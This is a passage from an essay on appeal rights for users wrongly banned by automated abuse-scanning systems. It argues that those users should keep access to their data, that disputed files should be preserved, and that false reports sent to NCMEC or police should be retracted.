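Users need *access to their data* while they wait, partly because it may contain their defence. The father couldn't look at the second video that Google held against him, so he could only guess what it showed. Anthropic does better by letting banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they get depending on the violation. A company can't hand back abuse images, but it could withhold only the flagged files and release the rest. It should also keep a locked copy of the disputed material until the deadline for outside review has passed. If it deletes everything after rejecting an appeal, as Meta told Hanson it would, nobody can check the decision later.

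Finally, after a successful appeal, the company has to *correct the reports already sent*. The EU's rules on scanning messages require companies to rectify the consequences of errors without delay, which involves more than restoring the account. If the company reported the user to NCMEC or the police, it should send a retraction that identifies the original report, and ask each recipient to pass it on to anyone else who received the file. Amazon retracted more than a million reports in 2026, so retractions are feasible even in large numbers. The company should also delete the flag and the classifier's score from its records, so that the mistake can't count against the user the next time a monitor flags them.
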